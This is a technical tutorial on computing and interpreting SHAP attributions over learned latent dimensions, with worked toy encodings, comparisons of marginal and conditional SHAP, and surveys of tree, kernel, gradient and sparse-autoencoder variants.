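# SHAP attributions over latent dimensions: telling direct from indirect prediction of a target

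## Latent dimensions, Shapley values and the question of direct prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing one prediction of a machine-learning model among its input features. It comes from cooperative game theory and is usually applied to features with a plain meaning, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Researchers also apply it to the coordinates of a representation learned by another model. Nobody chose or labelled those coordinates, so researchers look at which ones receive credit to find out what the representation contains.

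Suppose a model predicts a target well from a learned representation, and SHAP spreads the credit over coordinates that also help predict other things. A natural reading is that the target has no representation of its own and the model infers it from quantities that tend to correlate with it. Applied researchers mostly draw this inference informally. No theorem supports it, and spread-out credit can have other causes.

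### Encoders and readout models

An encoder is a function that turns an input (an image, a sentence, an infrared spectrum) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each number is a latent dimension. Training determines what the numbers mean, but usually nothing in it forces each number to mean one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the 1980s the idea that a network can spread a concept over many units. Some encoders are trained to put each factor of variation on its own dimension, which produces what is called a disentangled representation, but this only partly succeeds. *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) reports that one such representation of handwritten digits mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole in the digit.

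A readout model is a second model that predicts a target from the embedding. It may be a linear regression, a set of decision trees or a small neural network, and the encoder normally stays frozen while the readout trains. Researchers who study language models call it a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard formal account. An original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ is its internal representation at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to some property of interest. In his example, $f$ classifies the sentiment of a text and $g$ is trained to predict the parts of speech. The probe's score depends on $f$, $g$ and the dataset used for each, so interpreting what it measures requires care.

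### What an accurate readout leaves open

Much of the probing literature gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that a representation contains the target just because a readout predicts it well.

An accurate probe may itself have learned to compute the target. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who randomised the task's labels so that the probe could succeed only by memorising them. They called the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity, and found that non-linear probes tend to have high accuracy but low selectivity. Probes can also decode a fair amount from an encoder with random weights. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the information-theoretic point that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so accuracy without a baseline is uninformative.

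The randomised-label control cannot detect when a readout gets the target from something correlated with it. Such a readout will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity is high. A control aimed at the particular correlate helps. *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026), which tested encoders of three-dimensional CT scans, considered whether a probe could score well by reading the size of an organ instead of the intended attribute. The researchers built attributes about which size carries no information, and concluded from the probe's scores on these that the probe was not relying on size.

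Analytical chemistry has a well-documented case of indirect prediction. Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues (2021), in *Cage of covariance in calibration modeling*, predicted the amounts of individual fatty acids in milk, salmon and pork from infrared spectra. Different fatty acids have almost identical spectral signals, so it is very hard to find a feature that belongs to just one of them in a complex sample. But total fat has a strong signal, and the amounts of individual fatty acids correlate with total fat. The regressions predicted 12 fatty acids in 890 milk samples and 22 in 663 salmon samples, explaining at least 60% of the variance in each fatty acid, and they could do so from features associated with total fat.

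The study, which used partial least squares regression and no SHAP values, revealed this by comparing covariances. If two fatty acids are both predicted from total fat, their predictions are more strongly correlated than their true amounts. Total fat, protein and lactose in milk served as the contrast. Each has a distinct spectral signature, and the correlations among their predictions matched those among the reference values.

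A breeder who wants cows whose milk has a different ratio of two fatty acids cannot use indirect predictions that always rise and fall together. Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues point out in *Visualizing indirect correlations when predicting fatty acid composition* that the covariances among fatty acids also shift with breed, age, feed and season. A calibration that relies on these covariances may therefore fail on next year's samples, and its original error figures would not reveal the problem.

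### Two questions about a target

The chemists' distinction carries over to embeddings. Indirect prediction uses only quantities correlated with the target, called its proxies. Direct prediction uses information about the target beyond what its known proxies supply. The distinction is therefore relative to a list of proxies, and adding a newly discovered correlate to the list may turn a direct prediction into an indirect one. An indirect prediction can be almost perfect if the proxies nearly determine the target, so high accuracy does not show that a prediction is direct.

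People who ask whether a representation "has" a target tend to conflate two questions. The first is about information, and asks whether the embedding improves prediction of the target once the proxies are known. The second is about geometry, and asks whether the target has a single coordinate. A dedicated dimension is a latent dimension that carries one quantity and little else, whereas a shared dimension contributes to the prediction of several quantities. An embedding can contain all the information about a target without having a dedicated dimension for it. Prediction can also be indirect even when one coordinate accounts for nearly all of it. In the case above, for example, a coordinate for total fat would dominate the prediction of every fatty acid.

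Which coordinates a readout relies on does not answer the information question either. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a result about this for a linear classifier with a maximum-margin objective and two classes. Even when a concept's own latent features separate the classes perfectly, the classifier still puts weight on correlated features, provided these also separate the examples closest to the boundary. (Their result concerns classifier weights, not SHAP values.)

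A readout may find a target fully present in an embedding even if the original network does not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a successful probe does not establish such use, and recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, to be followed by causal interventions.

### One target, three encodings

A small example keeps the questions apart. Let $a$, $b$ and $u$ be independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be

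$$t = 0.6a + 0.6b + 0.529u.$$

The coefficient 0.529 is the square root of 0.28, rounded, and makes the variance of $t$ equal to 1. The target has a correlation of 0.6 with both $a$ and $b$. These two are the proxies, which are of interest in their own right and which the encoder represents anyway. The remaining term $u$ is the part of $t$ that $a$ and $b$ do not determine.

Now take three encoders, each with three latent dimensions.

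| Encoding | Latent dimensions | Best readout | Variance of $t$ explained | Prediction | Dedicated dimension for $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $a$, $b$, noise | $0.6a + 0.6b$ | 72% | indirect | no |
| B | $a$, $b$, $t$ | $t$ | 100% | direct | yes |
| C | $a$, $b$, $u$ | $0.6a + 0.6b + 0.529u$ | 100% | direct | no |

In encoding A the noise is unrelated to everything else, so the readout can predict the target only from the proxies. Two inputs with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, one with $u = 1$ and the other with $u = -1$, have true targets of 1.429 and 0.371, but the readout returns 0.9 for both. The chemists' cage also appears if we add a second target built the same way from $a$ and $b$ but with its own independent remainder. The two targets have a correlation of 0.72, while their predictions from encoding A have a correlation of exactly 1.

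Encoding B needs no explanation because the readout copies the third coordinate. Encoding C is harder to interpret. It contains all the information about the target $t$, but no single coordinate represents $t$. The coordinates $a$ and $b$ each explain 36% of its variance, and $u$ explains 28%. The third coordinate is dedicated to $u$, the part of the target that the proxies do not supply. If $u$ turned out to be a familiar quantity and joined the list of proxies, the prediction would count as indirect, because the definition is relative to that list. The dimensions $a$ and $b$ are shared, since each is used to predict both itself and the target.

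A and C are easy to confuse because the two readouts give $a$ and $b$ the same weights and differ only in the third coordinate.

Accuracy separates encoding A, which stops at 72%, from the others only because the example has no measurement error, so 100% is known to be attainable. Suppose the recorded values of $t$ contain random error with a variance of 0.39. Then the readout from encoding B, which has the true target in its own coordinate, also explains about 72% of the variance in the recorded values. With real data the highest attainable score is rarely known, so a score of 72% could reflect either indirect prediction or direct prediction of a target measured with error.

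### The Shapley value

Because the score does not separate these cases, researchers examine how much each latent dimension contributed to the prediction. SHAP calculates these contributions using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players, and let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of them can earn without the rest. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

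$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds on joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive one at a time in random order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in the same way, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

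Suppose player 1 earns 10 alone, player 2 earns 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If player 1 arrives first, he adds 10, and if he arrives second, he adds 50 − 20 = 30. His Shapley value is the average, 20. Player 2 adds 20 if he arrives first and 40 if he arrives second, so his Shapley value is 30. The two values add up to 50, and the extra 20 the players earn by working together is split evenly.

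Four axioms, with $v$ of the empty group set to 0, single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: in the sum of two games, a player's share is the sum of his shares in each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that this is true even if the axioms apply only to games formed by adding and subtracting the subgames of a single game.

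### From players to features

To explain a prediction this way, somebody has to say who the players are and what a group of them earns. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made each feature a player, and let a group of features earn the model's expected output given the values of those features alone. With no features the expected output is the average prediction, $\phi_0$. With all of them it is the actual prediction $f(x)$. The SHAP values $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ cover the distance between the two:

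$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n.$$

Some earlier uses of the Shapley value in regression required training a new model for every subset of the features. SHAP uses one trained model and averages over the features missing from each subset.

Lundberg and Lee also restated the uniqueness result for explanations that, like this one, are sums of feature contributions. They required local accuracy (the contributions add up to the prediction, as in the formula above), missingness (an absent feature gets no credit) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, the credit for that feature must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

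When the features are latent dimensions, $f$ is the readout model, and each of the encodings A, B and C is a game with three players and eight possible groups. For the input with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in encoding A, the readout returns 0.9 and the average prediction is 0, so the three SHAP values must add up to 0.9. The calculation does not use the true target, which is 1.429 or 0.371.

De Mijolla and colleagues applied Shapley values to latent dimensions slightly differently. Their models took raw images, so the researchers mixed the latent coordinates of different images and decoded the result into an image before running the model. One test used synthetic pictures of simple shapes and a rule that classified each picture by the number of white pixels in its top half. Most of the credit went to two latent dimensions, the shape's vertical position and its scale. This attribution is correct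 for the rule, even though both dimensions serve other purposes and the target has no dimension of its own.

The theorem leaves the user to decide only what it means for a feature to be missing. The rule that defines this is called the value function, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure. The two usual rules draw the missing features either independently of the known ones or conditionally on them, and they agree only when the features are independent. The features are independent in encodings A and C, but in encoding B the third coordinate has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two.

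## How SHAP values are computed over latent dimensions

Drawing missing features independently of the known ones gives marginal SHAP, the simpler variant to follow by hand. For a latent vector $z$ and a group $S$ of its coordinates, Sarpong and Commey write the marginal value function as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\bigl[f(z_S, z'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

In practice, we keep the coordinates in $S$ from the input we want to explain and take the rest from a background example $z'$. We then run the readout $f$ on the mixture and average its output over many background examples.

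### From encoder to attribution profile

The procedure has six steps, and something can go wrong at each one. A researcher freezes the encoder, extracts the latent vectors, trains and validates a readout, chooses background data, runs an explainer, and averages the absolute SHAP values into an attribution profile.

If the encoder keeps learning while the readout trains, the target's labels change the representation, and the profile no longer describes the representation the researcher set out to study. Labels can also affect the encoder before it is frozen. In *CLAIRE*, Ghahramani and Zhou (2026) predict factory faults from the frozen latents of an autoencoder, an encoder trained together with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the embedding. But their training loss before the freeze included a term for classifying those same faults, so the latents may well contain fault information that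 came from the labels.

SHAP values over latent dimensions depend on how the embeddings are extracted and scaled. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, must be off during extraction, or the same input will give a different embedding each time. The scale of a coordinate also matters if the readout penalises large weights. Suppose encoding C stores $u$ at a tenth of its natural size, and the readout minimises the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of squared weights. The penalty barely changes the contributions of $a$ and $b$, but it halves that of $u$, from $0.529u$ to about $0.265u$, and SHAP reports the halved contribution. Standardising the latent dimensions before fitting the readout avoids this.

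The readout needs the most care because SHAP values describe only the readout. One danger is using a linear readout when the target depends nonlinearly on the embedding. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the dependence less linear, a linear logistic regression started putting weight on irrelevant features, as measured by the size of its coefficients rather than by SHAP values. A linear readout of an embedding can likewise put weight on irrelevant dimensions, which makes the profile look more diffuse than it should.

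Overfitting has a similar effect. If encoding A had 50 noise dimensions instead of one, and we fitted an ordinary least-squares readout to 200 examples, each noise dimension would pick up an accidental weight of about 0.035 on average, compared with 0.6 on $a$ and on $b$. Together, the noise dimensions would collect about 59% of the attribution. The readout would still explain roughly 62% of the variance in new data, when the best possible is 72%. A researcher who checked only this held-out score would see a moderately good readout, and might take the diffuse attributions as evidence that the encoder spreads the target over dozens of dimensions. Refitting the readout on fresh samples would expose the problem, because the accidental weights would change each time.

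The background data sets the average prediction from which SHAP measures attributions. Ghahramani and Zhou used the first $k$ rows of their training set, which is harmless if the rows are in random order but risky if they are sorted by date or class. Suppose the background in encoding A comes from a batch in which $a$ averages 1 instead of 0. SHAP then gives $a$ no credit for an input with $a = 1$, because 1 is the batch average. Averaged over all inputs (with normally distributed coordinates), the profile shifts from (0.50, 0.50, 0) to (0.59, 0.41, 0), although neither the encoder nor the readout has changed.

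A small background dataset also adds random error. With 100 rows, the estimated mean of $a$ has a standard error of 0.1, which shifts every SHAP value for $a$ by about 0.06.

The researcher also has to choose whether to explain a classifier's predicted probability or its log-odds. The conversion between them isn't linear, so the same readout can have different SHAP profiles depending on the choice.

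The last step turns many explanations into one profile. If $\phi_j(z^{(i)})$ is the SHAP value of dimension $j$ for input $i$, the share of dimension $j$ is

$$P_j = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_j(z^{(i)})|}{\sum_k \sum_i |\phi_k(z^{(i)})|}.$$

Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel. For a linear readout, each dimension's marginal SHAP values average to zero when the background matches the inputs. Dividing by the total discards the size of the effect, so a readout that explains 2% of the variance can have the same profile as one that explains 72%. The profile therefore means little without the score.

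Taking absolute values also raises a dimension's score when it moves the prediction in the wrong direction. De Mijolla and colleagues instead take the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct class and average its signed Shapley values over the data. These averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline that ignores the input, so each one measures how much its dimension helps the model predict correctly.

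### A linear readout, worked in full

For a linear readout $f(z) = \sum_j w_j z_j + c$, no search over groups is necessary. Adding coordinate $j$ to a group replaces its background average with its actual value, which changes the expected output by the same amount whichever coordinates are already in the group. An average of identical numbers is that number, so

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(z_j - \mathbb{E}[z_j]).$$

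Lundberg and Lee call this formula Linear SHAP and assume the features are independent. They give the starting value $\phi_0$ as the constant $c$, which is correct when every feature has mean 0. In general, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, $c + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$.

Take the input with $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $u = -1$ in encoding C, where the readout is $0.6a + 0.6b + 0.529u$. The background averages are all 0, so a missing coordinate contributes nothing, and the eight groups have these values:

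| Known coordinates | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $a$ | 0.600 |
| $b$ | 0.300 |
| $u$ | −0.529 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.900 |
| $a$, $u$ | 0.071 |
| $b$, $u$ | −0.229 |
| $a$, $b$, $u$ | 0.371 |

The share of $u$ is the weighted average of how much the prediction changes when $u$ is added to each group of the other dimensions. The changes are −0.529 − 0, 0.071 − 0.6, −0.229 − 0.3 and 0.371 − 0.9, which all equal −0.529. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1, so $\phi_u = -0.529$. The same calculation gives $\phi_a = 0.6$ and $\phi_b = 0.3$, and the three values add up to the prediction of 0.371.

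For the same input, the SHAP values of the three coordinates in encoding A are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9. In encoding B, they are 0, 0 and 0.371.

For the profiles we need the average size of each coordinate. If $a$, $b$ and $u$ are normally distributed, a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average absolute value of 0.798. Multiplying by the weights gives:

| Encoding | Mean absolute SHAP values | Attribution profile |
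|---|---|---|
| A: $a$, $b$, noise | 0.479, 0.479, 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0) |
| B: $a$, $b$, $t$ | 0, 0, 0.798 | (0, 0, 1) |
| C: $a$, $b$, $u$ | 0.479, 0.479, 0.422 | (0.35, 0.35, 0.31) |

(The shares for C add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

A and C both have diffuse profiles, but the prediction is indirect in A and direct in C. The only sign of this difference is the value of 0.31 for the third coordinate. Without knowing what that coordinate represents, a reader cannot tell from the value whether the coordinate adds new information about the target or is another proxy.

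Marginal SHAP gives credit only to coordinates that the readout uses. The readout in B doesn't use $a$ or $b$, so both get zero, even though each has a correlation of 0.6 with the target. Conditional SHAP would give them some of the credit.

### Trees

Gradient-boosted trees are a common choice of readout and have their own SHAP algorithm, TreeSHAP. A direct calculation would evaluate every tree once for each possible group of features, which takes on the order of $TLM2^M$ operations for $T$ trees of at most $L$ leaves each and $M$ features. TreeSHAP processes all the groups together as it moves down each tree, tracking what proportion of the groups of each size reaches each leaf. This takes on the order of $TLD^2$ operations, where $D$ is the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million, whether the embedding has 10 dimensions or 1,000. *Linear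 TreeShap* (2022) gives an even faster algorithm for the same exact values.

Suppose a tree splits on latent dimension $z_1$ and then on $z_2$, returning 1 if both are positive and 0 otherwise. The dimensions are independent, and each is positive half of the time, so the average prediction is 0.25. For an input where both are positive, knowing either dimension raises the expected prediction to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each dimension therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.375. An older heuristic by Saabas considers only the order of the tree's splits, so it would give 0.25 to $z_1$ and 0.5 to $z_2$. Lundberg and colleagues found that this heuristic systematically gives less credit to splits near the root of such trees.

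TreeSHAP has two variants, and researchers don't always report which one they used. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes both. Background SHAP averages over an explicit background dataset, which gives marginal SHAP values. Path-dependent SHAP needs no background data. It follows both branches wherever the tree splits on a missing feature, weighting each by the number of training examples that took it.

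The variants can disagree when latent dimensions are correlated. In the two-dimension tree, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign 80% of the time, so the average prediction is now 0.4. With background SHAP, knowing either dimension alone gives an expected prediction of 0.5, and each dimension gets 0.3. With path-dependent SHAP, knowing $z_1$ alone gives 0.8, because 80% of the examples recorded at the lower split had a positive $z_2$. Knowing $z_2$ alone gives only 0.5, because the examples recorded at the top split were evenly divided. So $z_1$ gets 0.45 and $z_2$ gets 0.15, although they have the same role in the readout. This gap comes from the order of the splits, not from correlation alone, since exact conditional expectations would be 0.8 in both cases and would again give 0.3 each. An ensemble whose trees split in different orders will reduce the gap, but probably not eliminate it.

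Path-dependent SHAP was the default in the software that Lundberg and colleagues released, with feature independence as an option. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that the XGBoost package has the path-dependent variant built in, while the `shap` package limits background SHAP to 100 background samples. Part of the reason is the amount of computation background SHAP requires. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), part of the computation in the `shap` implementation grows with the number of explained inputs times the number of background rows, while the computation in newer algorithms grows only with their sum. With 10,000 of each, the product is 100 million and the sum is 20,000.

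### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP works for any readout, because it only needs to run the model. It turns the Shapley calculation into a weighted regression. Each group of features is one data point, its value $v(S)$ is the outcome, and the explanatory variables record with a 1 or a 0 whether each feature is in the group. The coefficients $\phi_j$ minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

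Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values. The empty group and the full group have infinite weight, so the solution must exactly reproduce the average prediction for the empty group and the actual prediction for the full group. With three latent dimensions, the other six groups each have a weight of 1/3. With ten dimensions, a group of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a group of five.

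Anyone implementing this from secondary sources should check the weights. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) gives the regression weight as $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$, but this is the coefficient from the Shapley formula. With three features, it gives groups of two features twice the weight of single features, and if the features interact, the regression no longer returns Shapley values.

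Using every group of $M$ latent dimensions takes time on the order of $2^M + M^3$. Ten dimensions have 1,024 groups and twenty have about a million. An embedding with 128 dimensions has more than $10^{38}$, so the software has to sample them. Each sampled group needs one run of the readout per background row, so explaining a single input with 2,000 groups and 100 rows takes 200,000 runs. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that getting low-variance SHAP values for their kidney-disease data, which had 333 features, would have taken almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP has no sampling error on the same kind of model.

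Sampling error matters more for a profile than for a single explanation. An unused dimension should have a SHAP value of 0, but its estimates will fall slightly above or below. Taking absolute values makes all of these errors positive, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. Suppose a non-linear readout uses one dimension, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.8, and does not use 100 others, whose estimates are off by 0.01 on average. The unused dimensions then have a total of 1.0, more than half of the attribution. Running the explainer again with more groups will reveal this error, but checking that the values add up to the prediction won't, because KernelSHAP forces them to add up.

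### Gradients for neural readouts

If the readout is a neural network, its gradients can be used to approximate SHAP values faster. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network. Deep SHAP calculates SHAP values for small components of the network and combines them layer by layer, much like the chain rule. When the reference is the average input, the approximation treats the features as independent and the network as linear.

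GradientSHAP draws a background example $z'$, picks a random point on the straight line from $z'$ to $z$, and multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between $z$ and $z'$. Averaging over many draws estimates

$$\phi_j \approx \mathbb{E}_{z',\,\alpha}\left[(z_j - z'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\bigl(z' + \alpha(z - z')\bigr)\right],$$

with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. One backward pass covers all the latent dimensions at once, which makes the method practical for large embeddings.

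For a linear readout, the gradient formula gives the same answer as the closed form, but for other readouts it may not. Take $f = z_1^2 z_2$ and a single background example at zero. Changing only one dimension leaves the output at zero, so the Shapley value splits the output equally. The gradient formula gives two thirds to $z_1$ and one third to $z_2$, because the output is more sensitive to the squared term along the line from the background example to the input. Both sets of attributions add up to the prediction. With a dozen or so latent dimensions, a researcher can enumerate every group of dimensions for a few inputs and measure the gradient formula's error.

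### Other computations with similar names

Several other methods combine Shapley values with latent spaces. The similarity is mostly in vocabulary, since they divide different outputs among different players.

| Computation | Players | Output divided among them |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on a readout | latent dimensions | the readout's prediction of the target |
| Splicing and decoding | latent dimensions | the original model's prediction |
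| SHAP on an encoder | raw inputs | the value of one latent dimension |
| Latent SHAP with a one-way map | features that people have named | the original model's prediction |
| Latent SHAP with an autoencoder | latent dimensions, converted to raw inputs | the original model's prediction |
| Ranking by reconstruction | latent dimensions | the decoder's output |

For an image model $f$, the splicing method of de Mijolla and colleagues takes the coordinates in $S$ from the image $x$ and the others from a second image $x'$, which gives the value function

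$$\tilde v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f\bigl(\tilde x(z_S(x) \sqcup z_{\bar S}(x'))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the decoder and $\sqcup$ joins the two sets of coordinates. There is no readout, so the shares show what the original model responds to, which SHAP on a readout cannot show.

Their test with simple shapes also gave a sensible explanation of a single picture. In this test, a rule classified pictures by the white pixels in the top half. The picture had a large shape entirely in the lower half, so the correct class was the one for no white pixels. The shape's vertical position received most of the credit, and its size received a negative value because a large shape would normally suggest a different class.

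The splicing method depends on the quality of the decoder and the latent dimensions. Even when all the coordinates come from $x$, the model receives a reconstruction, not the original image. In a test with handwritten digits, de Mijolla and colleagues explained a rule that detected whether the digit contained a closed hole. The digit's identity received the most credit, followed by writing style and stroke thickness. The representation in this test mixed stroke thickness with hole size, which they warn can slightly corrupt the explanation.

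Ghahramani and Zhou applied SHAP in the opposite direction, with sensor readings as the players and a latent dimension as the output. One of their datasets came from a semiconductor plant and had more than 500 features. They plotted which readings most influenced each of four latent dimensions. These plots can help interpret a latent dimension, but they don't show whether the fault classifier uses it. Ghahramani and Zhou present the analysis as identifying the inputs that contribute most to fault predictions, but the SHAP calculation they list covers only the encoder, so a sensor could strongly influence a latent dimension that the classifier doesn't use.

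Two methods are called "Latent SHAP". The one by Bitton and colleagues explains a model through features that people have named, such as "smiling" or "arched eyebrows" in a photo of a face. Splicing requires a way to convert features back into images, but this method only needs to convert images into features. Bitton and colleagues run the model on many mixed inputs and convert those inputs to the named features, so that each feature vector has a known prediction. To value a group of named features, they average the predictions for these vectors, giving more weight to nearby ones, and then fit a KernelSHAP-style regression. The named features aren't latent dimensions in the sense of coordinates that a model has learned.

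The other Latent SHAP, from the software package shap_enhanced, is meant for time series. It applies SHAP to the latent dimensions of an autoencoder, and the function it explains is the decoder followed by the original model. It then multiplies the latent SHAP values by the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each decoded value with respect to each latent dimension, to get an attribution for each raw input.

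After this last conversion, the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For example, if a decoder doubles a single latent number and the model returns its input unchanged, moving the latent dimension from 0 to 1 moves the prediction from 0 to 2, so the dimension's SHAP value is 2. The Jacobian is also 2, so the method gives the raw input a score of 4, twice the change in the prediction. The converted scores may still be useful for highlighting parts of a time series, but they are no longer Shapley values.

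*Efficient structuring of the latent space for controllable data reconstruction and compression* (Trunz, Weinmann and colleagues, 2022) ranks an autoencoder's latent dimensions by their contribution to the decoder's output, to find out how many the autoencoder needs. Missing dimensions are set to zero. The data recorded how materials look under different lighting and viewing angles. Eight dimensions captured about 98% of the total contribution for a leather sample, while a fabric needed 12 and a carpet 17. The paper also proves that for a linear model this ranking agrees with singular value decomposition, the standard method for finding the best low-dimensional approximation.

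Such a ranking does not involve a target, so a dimension could be vital for reconstructing an image but useless for predicting the property a researcher cares about, or the reverse. Trunz and colleagues put the limit for exact Shapley values at 20 to 25 players, and they used an approximation throughout. On the material data, the approximation took 26 seconds for 8 latent dimensions and about 2 hours 20 minutes for 128, with the time roughly quadrupling each time the number of dimensions doubled.

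### Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of zero

A sparse autoencoder is trained on the internal activations of another network. It re-expresses each activation vector in terms of a large set of latent dimensions, of which only a few are active (not zero) for any given input. The hope is that each one stands for a single recognisable concept. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, make these latents the players of a game as one application of a framework for finding redundant features. Let $h(x)$ be the network's activations, $E$ and $D$ the encoder and decoder of the sparse autoencoder, and $g$ the rest of the network. For a group $S$ the output is

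$$f_S(x) = g\bigl(D(M_S\,E(h(x)))\bigr),$$

where $M_S$ is a mask that sets every latent outside $S$ to zero. The masked vector goes through the decoder, and the network carries on from the result. As with splicing, this explains the original network and not a readout. Even with every latent present, $g$ receives the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h(x)$, so whatever the reconstruction loses is outside the game.

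Zheng and Raskutti average the output over all inputs before comparing groups, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. If we did the same for encoding C, with the readout as $f$ and missing coordinates set to zero, every coordinate's contribution would be zero, because $a$, $b$ and $u$ are negative as often as they are positive. An attribution profile avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value of each input's contributions before averaging.

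Setting a latent to zero with a mask measures how the output would change if the latent were switched off, while drawing it from background data measures how the output would change if the latent had a typical value. The two methods agree for a linear readout of latents with mean 0, as in the running example, but can differ when the readout is non-linear. For example, if $f = z_1^2$ and $z_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, then at $z_1 = 1$ the latent gets a credit of 1 against zero but a credit of 0 against the background, because the background average of $z_1^2$ is also 1.

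When the latents are never negative, zeroing and background data can give quite different profiles, even for a linear output. Suppose the output is the sum of two latents. The first is active for 10% of inputs, always with the value 5, and the second is always active, with values spread evenly between 4 and 6. With zeroing, their mean absolute contributions are 0.5 and 5, so the second latent accounts for 91% of the profile. With background data, the second latent contributes much less because its value, though large, varies little between inputs. The mean absolute contributions are then 0.9 and 0.5, and the first latent accounts for 64% of the profile.

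Zeroing masked latents makes the calculation smaller when latents are sparse. A latent that is already zero doesn't change when masked, so it gets no credit and can be left out. If 50 of a sparse autoencoder's 16,000 latents are active, the calculation only needs to include those 50. Replacing masked latents with values from background data requires including all 16,000, and an inactive latent can receive credit for being less active than usual. Even 50 latents form about $10^{15}$ groups, too many for an exact calculation, so the SHAP values have to be approximated by sampling or with gradients.

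## Marginal and conditional SHAP when latent dimensions are correlated

In encoding B, anyone who knows that $a$ is high should expect $t$ to be high as well, because the two are correlated. Marginal SHAP does not use this, and draws a missing $t$ from the whole background dataset. Conditional SHAP draws it only from inputs that have the same value of $a$. Its value function averages the readout's output over the inputs $z'$ that share the known coordinates:

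$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z') \mid z'_S = z_S\bigr].$$

The name SHAP covers both variants. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional formula, found that formula hard to compute, and used the marginal one as an approximation. Sarpong and Commey point to a catalogue of at least four "Shapley values for model explanation" and ask every paper to name the one it computes.

### Two correlated dimensions

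Take two latent dimensions with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, both normally distributed, and a readout $f = \beta z_1$ that ignores $z_2$. The average value of $z_1$ among inputs with a given $z_2$ is $\rho z_2$. The four groups therefore have these values:

| Known coordinates | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $z_1$ | $\beta z_1$ | $\beta z_1$ |
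| $z_2$ | 0 | $\rho\beta z_2$ |
| $z_1$, $z_2$ | $\beta z_1$ | $\beta z_1$ |

With the marginal values, $z_2$ adds nothing to either group, so $\phi_2 = 0$ and $\phi_1 = \beta z_1$. With the conditional values, $z_2$ adds $\rho\beta z_2$ when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second. The average is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta z_2, \qquad \phi_1 = \beta z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta z_2.$$

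Conditional SHAP gives the unused dimension credit for predicting the used one. The unused dimension's share of the attribution profile is 26% at a correlation of 0.6 and 39% at 0.85, and it approaches 50% as the correlation approaches 1.

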